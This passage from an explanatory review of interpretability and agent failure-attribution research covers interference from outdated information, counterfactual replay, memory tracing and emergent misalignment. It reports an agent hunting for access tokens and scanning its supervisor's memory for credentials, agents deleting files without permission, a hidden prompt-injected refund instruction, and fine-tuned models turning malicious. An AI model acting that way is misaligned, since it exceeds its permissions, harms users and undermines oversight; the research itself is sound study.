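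The researchers then asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the known-answer features down far enough, the model declined to answer. The model had already declined when asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's less famous authors, but it invented a paper for him when the researchers turned the known-answer features up.

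The interventions work in both directions, which is causal evidence that the features can control whether the model answers. The evidence is limited to a few prompts, and the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Contrary to prediction, turning up the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism.

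This case fits the idea of unused information less well than harm pressure does. The model recognizes Karpathy's name and treats that as a sign that it can answer the question, but it doesn't seem to have a correct title that it fails to select. A catalogue would supply the missing title, but only if the model consulted it before familiarity with the name led it to answer.

### Words the model has to avoid

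An instruction not to say something also sets up a competition, because it has to name what it forbids. In people, trying not to think of a white bear can make the thought more frequent, which psychologists call ironic rebound. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in nine open models in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. Their 5,000 prompts introduce a topic, forbid a word ("do not mention sheep"), and continue with as many as 1,024 tokens of other text. They measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next.

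In most of the models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text, but GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound. To look for the source, the researchers disabled each attention head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one at a time. Of more than 1,000 heads, 26.7% made the word more likely and 29.7% made it less likely. Between 15 and 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80% of the effect. The strongest changed the word's logit by up to 4, enough to multiply its odds by about 55.

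The ablations are causal evidence that these heads influence the word's probability. They don't show that the prohibition causes the promoting heads to raise it, because mentioning any word tends to make it more likely for a while. Mann and colleagues compared their prompts with neutral ones that leave out the whole instruction, including the word. A prompt that includes the word "sheep" without forbidding it would be a better comparison. The researchers also measured probabilities rather than finished text, and a word with a tiny probability may never appear in the text even after a large relative increase.

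### Outdated information

Agents have to keep track of facts that change, such as a deadline or a delivery address, and the old versions usually stay in the conversation. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of text in which 46 variables each received between 3 and 400 values, and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 4 to 40 updates lowered it about as much as going from 40 to 400. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the right variable. Telling the models to disregard earlier values barely helped.

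*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models tested, old information disrupted recall of new information more than the reverse. More than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty. Both studies are purely behavioural, so the models could be either losing the current value or keeping it and selecting another.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied the decode-then-patch test to this question. The researchers wrote dialogues in which a user revises a preference, for example from gluten-free to Mediterranean food, and trained a linear probe on the final layer to identify the current value among 21 candidates. When the model answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% in a Qwen model and 82.2% in a Llama model. With shuffled labels, the figure was between 3.2% and 6.4%. So the vector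 that produced the wrong answer contained enough information to identify the right one.

The researchers also measured how attention was divided:

share of old values = *A*(old) / (*A*(old) + *A*(current))

where *A* is the total attention on the old or current values at the point where the model answers. In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher on failures than on correct answers, after adjusting for the prompt's length. That difference is only a correlation.

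To test causation, Guo and colleagues paired each of 120 prompts on which Qwen had failed with a similar prompt on which it succeeded. The paired prompt had the same values in the same positions, but the earlier values belonged to other variables, so they no longer competed with the current one. Copying late-layer activations from the successful prompt recovered 78.1% of the difference in the answer's score, while copying early- and middle-layer activations recovered nothing. Copying the keys of the old values recovered 49.2%, but copying the key of the current value made the score worse (−21.3%). The main problem was therefore how strongly the old values matched the query.

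Pythia-160M is small enough to test head by head. Removing the heads that seemed to promote old values corrected 38.4% of the old-value errors in examples set aside for testing, compared with 8.7% for removing random heads from the same layers. More than 60% of the errors remained, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

A simplified one-layer model shows why updates add up even if the current value always has the highest attention score. If *s*(current) is its score, *s*(*j*) is the score of old value *j*, and *T* is the softmax temperature, which sets how sharply attention favours higher scores, the odds of selecting the current value are

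exp(*s*(current)/*T*) / Σ exp(*s*(*j*)/*T*)

Suppose *T* is 1 and the current value scores 1 point higher than each old value. With one old value, the current value's odds are 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. With eight old values, the odds fall to 2.7 to 8, a probability of about 25%, although the current value's score hasn't changed and nothing has erased it.

If this account is right, shifting attention toward the current value should correct the answers. Guo and colleagues added a bonus to the attention scores of the current value in selected heads and subtracted the same amount from those of the old values. Accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 41.7% to 88.6%, while repeating the current value just before the question raised it only to 65.4%. In Mistral-7B, repeating the value worked better than shifting attention, and in Qwen2.5-14B, where the researchers used a bonus of fixed size, shifting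 attention raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.7%. The method needs the right value in advance to direct attention to it, so the experiment is better evidence about the cause than about a practical remedy.

The same explanation may not apply to the most capable models. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 warehouse and software operations and asked about the current state. Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 18. Both got all 40 right when the prompt listed the current state. With only the logs, the models had to work out the state from a long chain of changes, and they may have failed to do so. Without access to the models' activations, the researchers could not tell whether the models had failed to work out the state or had worked it out but not used it.

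Most of this evidence comes from prompts that researchers built to cause interference. *Lost with a Map* (2026) instead started from errors that arose during longer conversations, and hid the passage that had supplied the outdated value. This improved the match with the correct database record in 13 of 29 errors by a Qwen model and 34 of 121 by a Llama model. When the Llama model had answered correctly, hiding the outdated passage broke only 9 of 702 answers, whereas hiding the passage with the current value broke 592. Outdated values therefore caused some of these errors, but hiding them didn't improve most of the Llama errors.

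Outdated documents from a search tool cause a related problem, because whether a document still holds depends on the date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) copied the activations for a date on which an old document was valid into a prompt with a later date. This moved the answer towards the outdated one by 23.08 logits in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 7.82 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Changing the date in the text had almost exactly the same effect (23.07 and 7.78), as expected, because the activations were patched before the first layer, which is nearly the same as retyping the date. The timing in the Qwen model is more informative. The date's effect reached the answer position only in late layers, with 54% of it there by layer 59 and 90% by layer 75. The 20 examples for each model were all ones in which it took account of the date, so they show how the date influences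 the answer in those cases but not where the process fails in others.

### Misleading comments in code

Programmers often change a function without updating the comment that describes it. For *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions: one whose code matches its name and comments, one with a misleading word, such as "odd" for "even", and one with a small change to the code instead. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had to predict the code's output. Conflicts lowered accuracy by an average of 39.7 percentage points, and many of the wrong answers matched what the misleading words implied.

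The researchers then patched the residual stream between the matching and conflicting versions, in both directions, at every layer and at every token from the first one that differs. A recovery of 1 again means the full effect.

| Where they patched | Layer with the strongest effect | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | About 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | About 10–11 | 0.52 |
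| The final token, just before the answer | About 23–26 | 1.00 |

The results are causal, but those in two of the three rows are almost inevitable, because patching the changed word in an early layer amounts to editing the prompt, and patching the final token in a late layer amounts to copying the answer. The tokens in between are more informative. There was typically just one per run, such as the "0" in a test of whether a number is even, so a follow-up study would have few places to search. The recovery of 0.52 for these tokens is somewhat inflated, because Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only tokens that recovered at least 0.3.

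The same problem also affected the tests that the models wrote for the code. The share of correct checks fell by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of conflict. Up to 15% of the checks used inputs for which the code and the misleading description give the same result, so they passed without revealing the disagreement.

None of this establishes that the models computed the right output and then failed to use it. They did well when the code and the comment agreed, but they could have used either one, as in the Stroop task. Testing a probe for the true output on the runs where the model followed the comment would help show whether the model had computed it.

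### Risk, deliberation and destructive actions

An agent can also represent the danger of an action and take it anyway. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an agent that had to fix a bug and submit the digitally signed result. It lacked the signing credentials and reported this. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The agent then searched the file system for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active at the start of the search and grew stronger during the memory scan, alongside features for persisting after failure.

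These readings are correlational. They suggest that the model represented the search as risky, though Anthropic found no clear evidence that it represented the search as wrong. Anthropic suggests that the drive to finish the task outweighed the risk, but acknowledges in the card that this is speculation.

To test for causation, Anthropic's researchers studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission or overwriting another developer's work. They took real transcripts from the company's use of its coding agent, cut each one off just before the destructive step, and had an earlier version of the model continue from there many times. Sometimes the model wrote out reasoning before acting, which generally made the destructive step less likely.

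They then steered the model with emotion vectors, which are computed by comparing activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. Anthropic had found in separate work that adding such vectors could change which of two activities a model preferred. For the destructive actions, the researchers also used persona vectors, which represent character traits.

| Vector added | Reasoning before acting | Destructive actions |
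|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful traits, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

Surprisingly, a "peaceful" vector leads the model to delete more files. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think. The vectors causally affect both reasoning and destructive actions. It is reasonable to infer that they change the actions by changing the amount of reasoning, but to confirm this, the researchers would have to steer the model while holding its reasoning fixed.

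The researchers also examined transcripts without steering, comparing the steps before a destructive action with the steps before harmless reasoning in otherwise similar runs. Positive emotion vectors were more active before the destructive actions, and negative emotion and carefulness vectors were less active. This evidence is correlational, but it agrees with the experiment and makes it more plausible that the vectors matter in ordinary runs. The card doesn't establish that the final version of the model behaves the same way.

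Other steering experiments show why researchers can't assume that a feature active during a bad action is causing it. When Anthropic's researchers turned down a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in the credential case, the search became less common and the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. Turning the feature up also made the search less common, because the model more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other cases, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely and a larger one led to refusal. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the idea of the risky action and a negative judgement of it, so its activity during the search doesn't show whether it was making the search more or less likely.

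## Finding the step and control process that broke in an agent

Patching and steering work on one particular input, but each model call in an agent's run has a new input, and a run sometimes has a hundred or more calls. If the final report cites a paper that doesn't exist, the cause may be a bad search an hour earlier or a note the agent saved the week before. Investigators therefore usually look for the step that went wrong before they look inside the network.

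### The decisive error

Most work on this problem uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a trajectory *τ* ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success. Take a failed run, keep everything before step *t*, and replace the action at *t* with a correct one. If *τ*(*t*) is the resulting run, step *t* is a decisive error when

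*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*(*t*)) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure.

Suppose a research agent adds an invented fifth paper to its list at step 4 and skips the catalogue check at step 9. Correcting either step would make the run succeed, so both are decisive, but under this rule only step 4 is the cause. That doesn't help an operator who can add a check but can't retrain the model.

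Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the responsibility between the steps instead. The calculation starts from a run with both steps correct, introduces the errors one at a time in every possible order, and credits each error with the change it makes to the outcome. This run fails only when both errors are present, so the error introduced last gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0. Each error comes last in one of the two orders, so each step gets an average credit of one half.

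The halves don't show how many repairs the run needs, though. If the agent had instead made two errors that were each enough to spoil the list, each would again get one half, but the run would still fail if only one were corrected, so no single step would be decisive.

Which mistake counts as decisive also depends on what happens after the correction. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this repairs all the later errors too, so the first mistake in any run that could still succeed would count as decisive, even if it was harmless. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the system continue by itself from the corrected step, and it may then make another mistake.

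Many failures may have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines 596 failed runs on airline and retail tasks, checking at every point whether the remaining correct actions could still have produced the required result. This stopped being possible at some point in only 66 runs (36.4% of the airline failures and 2.3% of the retail ones). The other 530 had no such point, as can happen when an agent gives up too early but could have succeeded until it stopped.

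Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, add two cases that the definition doesn't cover: a run can succeed despite containing errors, and the fault may lie in a prompt someone wrote before the run began.

### Finding the step by reading

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models can find the decisive error from the transcript alone. Their benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. The decisive error is defined counterfactually, by what correcting it would have changed, but the experts judged this by reading the logs.

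With 2025 models, the best method picked the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Jin and colleagues later repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Luna, either giving it the whole transcript at once or asking after each step whether an error had occurred. They used the original benchmark and the text portion of its successor, Who&When Pro.

| Right step found | Who&When, algorithm-generated systems | Who&When, hand-crafted system | Who&When Pro |
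|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole transcript | 27.4% | 18.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |

Length explains some of the difference between the first two columns. Runs from the algorithm-generated systems have at most ten steps, while runs from the hand-crafted system average 52 (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*).

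The higher scores on Who&When Pro are harder to interpret. Jiale Liu and colleagues released it in 2026 with 12,326 labels. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the researchers replayed recorded runs up to a chosen step and inserted one error there. They therefore know where each error is, whereas the experts behind Who&When had to infer it. But an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes by itself.

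*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found signs of this in another benchmark, AFTraj, whose test set has 108 inserted errors and 55 natural failures. A simple classifier that was given each step in isolation did better than GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors and worse on the natural failures, so the two tied overall. If a classifier can recognise a bad step without seeing the rest of the run, a high score is weak evidence that it can trace a failure to its origin.

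A method can also score well using only a step's position. In *Structural Baselines Matter*, the best position-only rule scored 96.4% on the retail tasks with conventional labels. On the 66 failures with a verifiable point of no return, the best such rule scored 44.2%, compared with 42.5% for random guessing.

### Running the counterfactual

Instead of predicting what a correction would have done, an investigator can restart the agent and find out. Counterfactual replay restarts a recorded run from a chosen step with one thing changed. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, starts with the smallest possible change, which is to let the same model decide again. The software keeps every action before step *k*, draws a new action at *k*, lets the agent continue, and repeats this many times. The step's effect is

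1 − *P*(failure | step *k* redrawn)

because the original run failed. Anthropic's researchers used much the same idea when they cut transcripts off just before a destructive action and had the model continue.

Shah's example is a support agent that receives a customer message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. Redrawing the tool call changes nothing, because the agent has already made the decision. Redrawing the decision sometimes prevents the refund. Redrawing the harmless lookup sometimes prevents it too, because the agent then makes all its later choices again, including the decision.

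Shah therefore treats the latest step whose effect is reliably above zero as the cause, and calls it the point of commitment. This is nearly the opposite of the earliest-error rule. In the run with the invented paper, the earliest-error rule selects step 4, while Shah's selects step 9, as long as the agent sometimes runs the check when it gets another chance.

The software also estimates Shapley values. Shah tested them on an artificial process that fails only if two steps both go wrong, which each does with probability 0.3 when redrawn. The exact share for each step is

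½(0.3 − 0.3²) + ½(1 − 0.3) = 0.455

and the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. Single-step effects count some of the responsibility twice. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, which gives effects of 0.91 and 0.70, although the two steps together account for only 0.91. All of Shah's validation used artificial processes like this one, where the right answer is known, so it doesn't show how well the method works on real agents.

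Redrawing a step can miss the cause of a recurring failure. If an agent makes the same mistake every time it reaches a certain situation, a new draw reproduces the mistake and the step seems to have no effect. The investigator then has to impose a different action, change a tool's result, edit the history or substitute another model. Shah's software allows all of these.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replace the agent's action at a step with a different one. A language model proposes three small corrections to each step, and a step counts as responsible if any of the three turns failure into success. On four benchmarks, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

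That figure mixes observed and predicted successes. The researchers could run the corrected code for programming tasks, but for web search and medical browsing, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. The researchers checked 30 repairs by hand on each of those two benchmarks and confirmed about 91% for web search and 86% for medical browsing.

A bigger problem is that the model proposing corrections had access to the right answer, although it was instructed not to use it directly. When the answer was removed, the repair rate on a set of hard search questions fell by 21 percentage points, from 21.9%. Many of the original repairs may therefore have worked by putting the answer into the run, which could make the run succeed from almost any step.

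DoVer, by Ming Ma and colleagues, is for systems in which one agent plans and others carry out the plan. As Bonagiri and colleagues describe it, DoVer splits the log wherever the planner makes a new plan, and a model reads the pieces and suggests what went wrong. DoVer then edits a plan or message at a saved checkpoint and resumes the run to test the suggestion. This takes fewer reruns than testing every step, but DoVer never tests a step that the model didn't flag when reading the log.

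REFLECT, by Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues, inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation and runs the agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that it has two useful controls, a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step. Without them, a successful rerun might only show that the agent benefits from any interruption or second attempt. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the repairs ran at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, while the controls ran at 0.2, which allows some randomness.

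### Freezing everything but the history

All these methods assume that a restarted run differs from the original only in the change under study. In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp pointed out that none of the papers on these methods reports measuring whether this is true. They proposed a reporting standard that requires anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history to freeze the agent's situation partway through a run, change only the history it sees, and let it continue. Labels based on finished transcripts, such as MAST's, don't meet this standard.

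The frozen situation has two parts. The environment state includes files, databases and web pages. The process state includes less visible things, such as open connections and the position of the random number generator. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four ways of changing the history:

| Manipulation | What changes | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | The investigator corrects earlier errors in the record | Whether seeing its own errors makes the agent fail again |
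| Provenance swap | The same words appear under a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent | Whether the source matters |
| Placebo history | Harmless or idealised text of the same length replaces the record | Whether the content matters or only the length |
| Counterfactual injection | The investigator adds an error, an outdated value or a summary | Whether the addition is enough to cause the failure |

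Earlier experiments show that such changes can have large effects. In one that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, the rate at which models explicitly corrected a wrong claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points when experimenters moved the same claim between the model's own reasoning and a message from a user, tool or memory. In another, with agents playing a repeated social dilemma, replacing most of an 80-round record with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%.

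Changing only the history measures the effect of what the agent sees, but an error may also have changed the agent's environment. If an agent deleted a file and the investigator removes the deletion from the record, the agent will continue as though the file still existed. To measure the error's total effect, the investigator has to restart from before the deletion or restore the file as well. The difference can be large. In a study of coding agents that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task began with a correctly reset code repository and 36.5% when they inherited the results of their earlier work.

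### When identical copies behave differently

Saving an agent's situation to replay later is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested their own snapshot software on 24 states from an agent benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed script chose every action, so no language model could add randomness. They saved each state, restored it in a new process with the same random seed, and compared what followed with the original live run.

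The restored snapshots were byte-for-byte identical, and five copies of each behaved the same as one another in all 24 states. But they diverged from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

The snapshots had left out the random number generator's position. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers. The live run had already used some of them, but every restored copy started again from the beginning, so the copies agreed with each other despite being wrong. When the researchers saved and restored the position too, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates. Replaying the recorded actions from the start, with the same seed, also worked in all 24.

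None of this affected the final grade, because the script kept retrying failed tools until they worked. Replay would therefore have looked perfect to anyone who compared only outcomes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such divergences change the behaviour of an agent run by a language model, but they could. For example, an agent might give up on the catalogue after a failed search, and an investigator could then mistake the effect of that chance failure for the effect of an edited history.

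Exact replay may not be possible with a model that another company hosts. When the researchers sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. The standard therefore allows a statistical test for hosted models. The investigator runs many continuations with and without the change, and checks that restored runs with an unedited history behave like live runs on average.

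### Tracing a failure through memory

Sometimes the fault is in a control process that outlasts any single run. An agent's memory is a good example, because the harness determines what to save after each session, what to keep and what to show the model later. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *HoMe*, describe a memory system in three stages:

*m*(*t*) = *C*(*m*(*t* − 1), *s*(*t*))

*r* = *R*(*m*(*T*), *q*)

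*a* = *A*(*q*, *r*)

Construction (*C*) updates the memory *m* after each session *s*. After the last session (*T*), retrieval (*R*) finds information *r* for a question *q*, and answering (*A*) produces the answer *a*.

Suppose the research agent learned in March that the chemist wrote only four papers, but in June it lists five. The diagnosis works backwards from the answer:

| Where the fact appears | What went wrong |
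|---|---|
| In the text retrieved for the question | The model had the fact and misused it |
| In the final memory but not in the retrieved text | Retrieval missed it |
| In an earlier version of the memory but not in the final one | A later session corrupted or deleted it |
| In no version of the memory | The system never wrote it down |

To make the last two distinguishable, HoMe saves a version of the memory files after every session. An investigator can then see what one session changed without reading hundreds of others. Separate AI agents diagnose the failed cases in parallel, another agent groups their findings by mechanism, and another edits the harness.

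These categories call for different repairs. If the system never saved the fact, its developer can change the code or prompt that creates notes. If the fact was in the model's context but the model didn't use it, better storage won't help. Investigators look for this kind of unused information with probes and patches.

On two benchmarks with long conversation histories, HoMe's edited harnesses scored 2.8 and 5.4 points higher than the original while using 59% and 41% fewer tokens per question. These results show that the whole procedure is useful, but not how many of the diagnoses were right. HoMe tries several harnesses and keeps a good one, so an edit based on a wrong diagnosis could still raise the score by chance.

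The diagnosis also doesn't establish that a missing fact caused the failure, because the model might have ignored the fact if it had been there. An investigator could test this by adding the fact to the retrieved text and asking the question again.

### Pipelines of several networks

Some systems pass information through several specialised networks. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) studied a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. One network detects objects and passes some of them to five classifiers. For example, if the detector finds a speed sign, a classifier reads the limit.

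They had no correct labels for each network's output, so they tested for consistency. They altered images with effects such as fog, snow or blur, and checked whether each network's output kept certain properties. The detector shouldn't report new objects because of fog, and a classifier's label should stay the same. The system fails on an image if any network breaks one of its rules. A network's failure contribution is, in principle,

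(system failures in which the network broke a rule) / (all system failures)

and the method then scales these figures into shares of the blame.

Chowdhury and D'Souza explain that blaming the first network that breaks a rule can be misleading, because a small earlier error may have caused the problem without breaking any rule. Counting over many images helps show which networks often go wrong, but the count is still a correlation. If poor detections regularly lead to wrong classifications, the detection and classification networks will both have high scores, and the scores won't show which network caused the other's errors.

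When the system fails on an altered image, the scoring procedure adds a fault to any network that ran on only one of the two versions, the original or the altered one, so a network can get a fault for an error it didn't make. For example, if the system fails on a foggy image in which the fog hid a speed sign from the detector, the speed-sign classifier gets a fault because it ran only on the original. The detector gets none for missing the sign, because its rules allow it to report fewer objects than it did on the original.

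Chowdhury and D'Souza also checked the method on three independent image classifiers. It estimated their accuracy to within 2 percentage points, but it identified a custom network as the weakest when another was slightly less accurate (79.84% against 80.00%). A replay would be better evidence about the railway system. Giving the classifier the detector's output from the clear image, while keeping the fog everywhere else, would show how much of the classifier's error came from upstream.

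### From the wrong step into the network

Once investigators know which step went wrong, they can try to find its cause in the agent's activations. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small and now old model, on live websites. At each step, the harness gave the model a list of actions available on the page. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list. For instance, when it had to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into an unlisted search box, though it could have clicked a "Shop" link.

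A linear probe could predict these inventions before the model wrote any tokens. Given one invented and one valid action, it ranked the invented one as more suspect about 80% of the time. The researchers then steered the model along a probe's direction and, separately, strengthened attention heads while weakening MLP layers. The last column below applies the resulting rates to 1,000 actions, of which 326 would have been invented without intervention.

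| Intervention | Inventions fixed | Valid actions broken | Inventions left per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering along the probe's direction | 85% | 7% | 96 |
| Strengthening all heads in layer 22 and halving the MLPs in layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% | 313 |
| The same, but also strengthening all heads in layer 27 | 5.9% | 27.6% | 493 |

Steering is the better remedy, but it doesn't explain much. The same direction lost much of its effect when the list of actions was changed from a structured data format to a numbered list. The direction must partly represent how the harness presents the page, so an engineer who relied on it could undo the repair by reformatting a prompt.

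The component results are weak for a different reason. The second row shows the best of many combinations, and it broke more than one valid action for every two inventions it removed. Overloading one MLP layer made the model produce invalid actions, but these were strings of nonsense, unlike the plausible search boxes it normally invents. An investigator who counted the invalid actions without reading them might have concluded that this layer was responsible.

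Aghzal and colleagues also struggled to make contrast pairs. They removed the model's correct action from the list, expecting the model to invent one, but it did so in only 38% of cases. The two runs then diverged after a single step, which left nothing comparable to patch. Corrupting the list with noise often had no effect, because the list and the history act something like an OR gate, where either one is enough. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element before and could recover it from its history.

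The group's position paper, *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, argues that such difficulties are general. It separates surface-level failures, such as a missing bracket in a command, from trajectory-level failures, such as looking up a footballer's statistics on Wikipedia when the user asked for ESPN. In the second case, each action may be valid even though the plan is wrong.

According to the paper, standard methods make three assumptions that trajectory-level failures break:

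- A few components or positions are responsible.
- The inputs stay comparable from one step to the next.
- Everything that determines the outcome is inside the model.

The last assumption fails whenever a website changes between visits, because the same computation can then succeed one day and fail the next.

The web study supports the first two points, but it is a fairly mild test of the argument because choosing an action that isn't on the list is an error at one identifiable step, where the probe detected it. A plan that goes wrong gradually over fifty steps would probably be much harder to trace. The researchers also didn't find a small group of components responsible for the error, though one may still exist.

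Two other methods use activations to find the wrong step. The activations usually come from a second model that reads the finished transcript, because developers of closed models don't expose the agent's own. The second model's activations can help locate an error, but they don't reveal the computation that produced it.

Jin and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B read each transcript and averaged its activations within each step. The average for the decisive step looked much like those for neighbouring steps, so they trained a small network, ReCast, on labelled failures to tell the steps apart, partly by comparing each one with the average step in successful runs. ReCast found the decisive step in 45.4% of Who&When's algorithm-generated runs and 33.3% of the hand-crafted ones, well above GPT-5.6 Luna. It reached 91.4% on Who&When Pro, but for that test it was trained on other runs from the same benchmark,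 so it may have learned what inserted errors look like.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues address a problem they call downstream contamination. After a wrong click, an agent may spend many steps trying to recover, and these later steps can look more suspicious than the click itself. Their method, SOAP, first gives each step a score *S* based on how unusual its activation is among steps from other failed runs. It then raises the scores of earlier steps that suspicious later steps depend on:

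final score of step *i* = *S*(*i*) + *γB*(*i*)

*B*(*i*) is the average score of the steps after *i*, weighted by the reading model's attention from each of them to step *i*. The setting *γ* controls the size of the correction. If *γ* is 0.6 and a wrong click scoring 4 leads to a single failed retry scoring 5, the click's corrected score is 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. The retry stays at 5 because it has no later steps.

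With a 9-billion-parameter reader, SOAP found the right step in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated runs and 34.5% of the hand-crafted ones. The correction added 8.5 percentage points to the first figure but only about 1 to the second, so downstream contamination may explain few of the remaining errors in the longer, hand-crafted runs. SOAP learns its scores without step labels, but the researchers used labelled runs to choose its settings.

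These methods are still wrong more often than right on natural failures, but they could reduce the number of replays needed. On one set of runs from another benchmark, ReCast ranked the labelled step first 35.7% of the time but placed it in the top five 78% of the time. An investigator could restart the agent from each of those five steps instead of from every step in the run.

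## Tracing a fault back to training

Investigators may find the step where an agent went wrong, or the feature behind it, and still not know how training produced weights that made the mistake likely. If they have copies of the model from before and after a stage of training, they can compare the copies to see what changed inside. If they have the training data, they can also search it for the examples responsible.

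### Comparing two versions feature by feature

Weight patching compares two versions of a model by copying weights between them, but comparing their activations is more common. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes the procedure that OpenAI's researchers used before they developed latent attribution. The procedure requires an original model, a fine-tuned version that misbehaves, and a set of prompts that bring out the misbehaviour.

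1. Run both models on the prompts and record how much the average activation of each sparse autoencoder feature changed.
2. Rank the features by how much they increased.
3. Steer the models with the top features. A feature is causally relevant if strengthening it in the original model produces the behaviour and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduces it.
4. Read the passages on which the relevant features are most active to work out what they represent.

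Only the steering in step 3 gives causal evidence. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on text from the original model's first stage of training, because they expected fine-tuning to reuse concepts the model already had.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which is how they discovered emergent misalignment.

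Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect with insecure code and with wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

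The researchers asked each model 44 open-ended questions, and a grading model flagged answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. It flagged 0% of the original GPT-4o's answers, 17.7% after training on insecure code, and 61.5% after training on subtly wrong health advice. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not cause misalignment, so the cause must have been the content of the answers rather than fine-tuning in general.

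The effect also appeared when the researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. They gave wrong answers high scores. A score contains much less information than a written example of bad advice, so they suspected that training was drawing on something the model had already learned. Some of the trained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

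To look for it, Wang and colleagues ranked 2.1 million features in GPT-4o and steered with the 1,000 whose activation had increased most. They kept the ten with the strongest effects on misalignment, limiting the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Several of the others represented sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

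Strengthening the toxic persona feature raised the original model's misalignment score from 0% to 57%. Weakening it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but OpenAI notes that this did not happen in the model trained on bad legal advice. The feature can therefore cause misalignment, and the misalignment of some fine-tuned models depends heavily on it.

The feature could also serve as an early warning. It was already more active than before when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad. Clear misalignment appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

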